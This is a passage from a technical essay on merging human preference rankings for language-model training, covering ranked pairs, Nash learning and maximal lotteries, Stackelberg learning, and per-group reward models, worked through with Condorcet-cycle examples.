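At least one public dataset has used a variant of ranked pairs to merge human annotators' rankings into one. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes 161,443 messages in 35 languages, written and judged by more than 13,500 volunteers. Several volunteers independently ranked the replies to a message. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), which builds on this data, reports three or more annotators per message.

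Three annotators are too few for the rule to work as intended. When their majorities form a cycle of three, each majority is exactly 2 to 1, so none is the weakest, and the result depends on how the software breaks ties. Five annotators can give the three majorities in a cycle at most ten votes in total, and each majority needs at least three, so at least two tie for weakest. The smallest panel that can produce a single weakest majority has seven people. For example, if three rank the responses A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A and two rank them C, A, B, then A beats B 5 to 2, B beats C 5 to 2 and C beats A 4 to 3.

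Cycles may also have had few chances to occur. The collection settings that Kilcher and colleagues list allow at most two replies per message, too few for a cycle, although the settings varied during the project. Under the guidelines, volunteers were also supposed to rank by accuracy and helpfulness, not personal beliefs, which should have made their rankings more alike.

The dataset gives each reply its final rank, but a rank doesn't show whether ranked pairs skipped a majority preference. Kilcher and colleagues don't report how often that happened, and they don't compare ranked pairs with another way of merging rankings. Their models trained with RLHF beat the versions without it on some benchmarks but not others. They suggest this may be because their reward models learned from replies written by people, while InstructGPT's learned from replies written by the model itself. OpenAssistant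 therefore shows that ranked pairs is practical, but not that it produces a better model.

### Training towards a mixture

Nash learning from human feedback, which Google DeepMind introduced, does without a single ranking of responses. It replaces the reward model with a general preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses, estimates the probability that a person prefers one to the other, and can represent a cycle. Two language models then compete to produce the response that people would prefer. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, where neither model can do better by changing how it responds.

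The equilibrium may be a mixture of responses. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of A, B and C. The mixture's margin against a single response is the share who prefer the mixture's output minus the share who prefer that response. At equilibrium, no response can beat the mixture, and in a cycle of three all the margins are zero:

against A: −0.4b + 0.1c = 0, so c = 4b

against B: 0.4a − 0.2c = 0, so c = 2a

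Since the probabilities add up to one, a = 2/7, b = 1/7 and c = 4/7. The margin against C is also zero, since −0.1a + 0.2b = 0. The table shows how often people would prefer each policy's output to a given response, counting identical responses as 50 percent.

| Policy | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50% | 70% | 45% |
| Always B | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| Always C | 55% | 40% | 50% |
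| Each a third of the time | 45% | 53% | 52% |
| A 2/7, B 1/7, C 4/7 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Every policy other than the equilibrium mixture loses to at least one response. Voting theorists call this mixture a maximal lottery, and Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) prove in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* that Nash learning optimizes for it. This holds even when annotators must choose between responses they like equally, as long as they choose at random.

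Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the equilibrium is a single response exactly when a Condorcet winner exists, and that this response is the winner. Cycles among the other responses then have no effect. When there is no winner, the equilibrium mixes only responses from the top set, the smallest group whose members all beat every response outside it, and may leave some of them out. In one of their examples, four responses form a cycle, but the equilibrium gives three of them a probability of one third each and the fourth a probability of zero.

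Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the idea by training a small language model to name a favourite colour, using batches of 2,048 simulated comparisons. One test used the preferences from the five-annotator example, where a Bradley–Terry fit puts B above the Condorcet winner A. Ordinary RLHF produced the colour in B's position almost every time, while a Nash-type method produced the Condorcet winner. When the preferences formed an evenly balanced cycle, RLHF settled on one arbitrary colour, while the Nash-type method named each about a third of the time. Because the experiment used only three one-word answers and simulated annotators, it mostly confirms the mathematics.

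Maximal lotteries also have an advantage that doesn't depend on cycles. Halpern and colleagues describe a result about distortion, which measures how far a rule's average benefit to annotators can fall short of the best possible. If annotators choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, no rule that uses only anonymous comparisons has substantially lower distortion than a maximal lottery.

### What the mixture does to the answers

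Two people who send the same prompt will get different responses 57 percent of the time, since 1 − (2/7)² − (1/7)² − (4/7)² = 28/49. That variation may be welcome when the prompt asks for a poem, but it is harder to defend when the responses differ over whether to give medical advice.

The probabilities also don't reflect how many annotators rank each response first. In the example population, 45 percent rank A first, 30 percent B and 25 percent C, yet the mixture produces C most often. In a cycle of three, each response's share is proportional to the majority margin between the other two. If the majority for A over B grew from 70 to 80 percent, A's share would fall from 29 to 22 percent and C's would rise to 67 percent.

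Small changes in the population can matter even more. As the majority for C over A shrinks towards 50 percent, C's share approaches two thirds. If A then gains even a tiny lead over C, A becomes the Condorcet winner and C's share drops to zero. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), which applies these lotteries to ranking AI models, shows that a shift in the mix of users can change the lottery even if every majority keeps its direction. It proposes optimising for the worst case over a range of plausible populations.

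Near-duplicates can cause similar jumps. Halpern and colleagues note that exact copies don't affect a maximal lottery, but near-copies can, however close they are. For example, if A barely beats C, a slight rewording of C may barely beat A, and A is then no longer the Condorcet winner.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues also argue that maximal lotteries protect against irrelevant alternatives, and their colour test supports this when there is a Condorcet winner. The protection is weaker when there is a cycle. If A and C are the only responses, the lottery always produces C. Adding B gives A a 2/7 chance, although nobody has changed their mind about A and C. Adding B also makes ranked pairs move A from below C to above it.

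In practice, Nash learning also penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. Let τ be the strength of that penalty. At equilibrium, the probability of each response is then proportional to

starting probability × exp(P(response over mixture) / τ)

where P is the probability that people prefer the response to one drawn from the mixture. If the starting model produces the three responses equally often and τ is 0.1, the result is about 44 percent A, 21 percent B and 35 percent C. This is the order of the Bradley–Terry fit, because a strong penalty keeps the mixture close to even, and a response's success against an even mixture is its average win rate. C overtakes A only if τ is below about 0.046.

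An exact equilibrium can't lose a majority comparison under the preferences it was trained on, but a real trained model may lose one because of errors in the preference model, the penalty or incomplete training. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) compared small language models on 500 new prompts, with another AI model as the judge. The judge preferred a model trained by Stackelberg learning to one trained by Nash learning 54.9 percent of the time.

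*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* has the two models take turns. The leader answers first, and the follower then gives a revision meant to improve on that answer. In the example, without a penalty, the leader should always choose A, because the follower's best reply to A gets only 55 percent support, compared with 60 percent against C and 70 percent against B. Users would always get A first, with C available as a revision, but further revisions would go from C to B and back to A.

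### More labels and more ways to be wrong

A reward model assigns one score to each response, while an unrestricted preference model assigns one to each pair. Ranking 100 responses can therefore take 4,950 evaluations instead of 100. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), which separates preferences into a transitive part and a cyclic part, describes compact preference models that avoid this quadratic growth in evaluations, though they still have to learn more from the labels than a reward model does.

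Formenti and colleagues compare two ways of estimating preferences in a simple case. They assume that true preferences contain no cycles and that the share of people who prefer one response to another is 50 percent plus the difference between the two responses' rewards. One method estimates the preference for each pair from that pair's labels alone, while the other estimates each response's reward from its average win rate and so uses all the comparisons. With K responses and the same labels, their upper bound on the largest error is greater for the pair-by-pair method by a factor of order √K.

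If every pair is close to an even split, the pair-by-pair method needs K/2 times as many labels to achieve the same typical error, where K is the number of responses. InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine responses, so the method would need between 2 and 4.5 times as many labels.

A language model that optimises against a preference model will find responses that the preference model overrates, so larger errors give it more to exploit. Formenti and colleagues argue this on theoretical grounds and did not test whether general preference models are exploited more often than reward models. Mistakes were common in their experiments, where a group of preference models disagreed with the AI judge on 24.3 percent of about 37,600 new comparisons.

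Labelling noise can also create cycles. In the earlier example where everyone agrees about quality, five labels per pair still form a cycle 9.7 percent of the time. A reward model would smooth out many of these errors. A preference model that reproduced these cyclic labels would lead Nash learning to mix all three responses, including the worst, even though the cycle arose only from having too few labels.

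### Separate rewards for separate groups

Developers can also fit a separate reward model to each group of annotators. In the example, each of the four groups has a consistent ranking that a reward model can fit, and the cycle appears only when developers combine the groups' preferences. Separate models keep the disagreement visible and postpone the decision about how to resolve it.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) models each annotator's reward as a weighted sum of a few shared reward functions. For each prompt, the system generates several responses, a jury of these personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Anyone can inspect the votes, and developers can change the rule without retraining the rewards. Adding an annotator only requires estimating a new set of weights, and Freedman cites evidence that ten comparisons can be enough.

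Freedman mainly uses instant runoff because near-duplicates don't split the vote. In the example, it eliminates C first, and A then beats B with 70 percent of the vote. Copeland returns a three-way tie. The cycle remains, since 55 percent of the jury would still prefer C to the instant-runoff winner, A, but a developer can see that in the votes. Freedman tested the system on simulated annotators with values from different centuries and found that both the jury and the voting rule could change the outcome substantially. How well the system works with real annotators is unknown.

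The groups can be hard to find. Both of these populations produce exactly the majorities in the example:

| Ranking | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30% | 30% |
| B, C, A | 30% | 15% |
| C, A, B | 25% | 40% |
| A, C, B | 15% | 0% |
| B, A, C | 0% | 15% |

If the jury voted by plurality, A would win in the first population and C in the second. As with the opposed factions discussed earlier, a developer can't tell from anonymous comparisons which population is the real one. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) concludes that this requires rankings of at least three responses, but it overlooks the results showing that two comparisons per person are sometimes enough.

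Once developers have separate rewards, they don't have to hold a vote. Halpern and colleagues list other options, such as showing several responses side by side, writing a consensus statement or matching each user with a suitable reward. Matching would give every user in the example their favourite response, so the cycle would no longer matter. But people might then mostly see answers that confirm what they already think.

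### When each option starts to pay

No study has compared these methods on human preferences with a known cycle rate, so any thresholds have to come from calculation.

Ranked pairs can be used however rare cycles are. Without cycles or ties it returns the majority ranking, and it takes little compute. Most of the effort goes into labeling, because a panel of at least seven people has to judge every pair. In the TASTE study of designers, 11.7 percent of prompts had a cycle, and on those prompts the rule would have had to disregard at least one majority preference. With only five designers per panel, though, majorities would often have been the same size, so the tie-breaking method would have decided which one to disregard.

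A general preference model needs many labels before it pays. In the example cycle, Formenti and colleagues' reward method misjudges each pair by 11.7 percentage points, however many labels it has. The pair-by-pair method has no such permanent error, but its estimates are noisier. If different people label each pair, it becomes more accurate on average from six labels per pair. When only some triples contain such a cycle, and the rest have nearly even preferences that a reward can match exactly, it needs far more:

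| Triples with a cycle like the example | Labels per pair before the pair-by-pair method is more accurate |
|---|---|
| All | 6 |
| 10% | about 60 |
| 1% | about 600 |
| 0.06%, the rate in the election surveys | about 10,000 |

The rates in this table are for cycles in the population. Rates measured in small panels, like those in TASTE, also include cycles caused by noise, so they would make the method look worthwhile before it is. Two things could lower the requirement. A trained model also learns from similar prompts, so it may need fewer labels on each one. Some preferences don't fit any reward exactly even without a majority cycle, which gives a general preference model an advantage that the cycle rate doesn't capture.

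Even with a perfect preference model, Nash learning without a penalty would mix responses only on prompts that have no Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues argue that Nash learning preserves minority preferences because a prompt almost certainly has no Condorcet winner when the number of responses is large. In the election surveys, however, only one contest in 253 had no Condorcet winner. If prompts were similar, Nash learning without a penalty would give a single answer to about 99.6 percent of them, even where 49 percent of people preferred something else.

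The cycle rate is the wrong measure for separate rewards because it doesn't reveal opposed factions. If 60 percent of a large group rank the responses A, B, C and 40 percent rank them C, B, A, both ranked pairs and Nash learning put A first every time. Separate rewards would still show that 40 percent of people rank A last.
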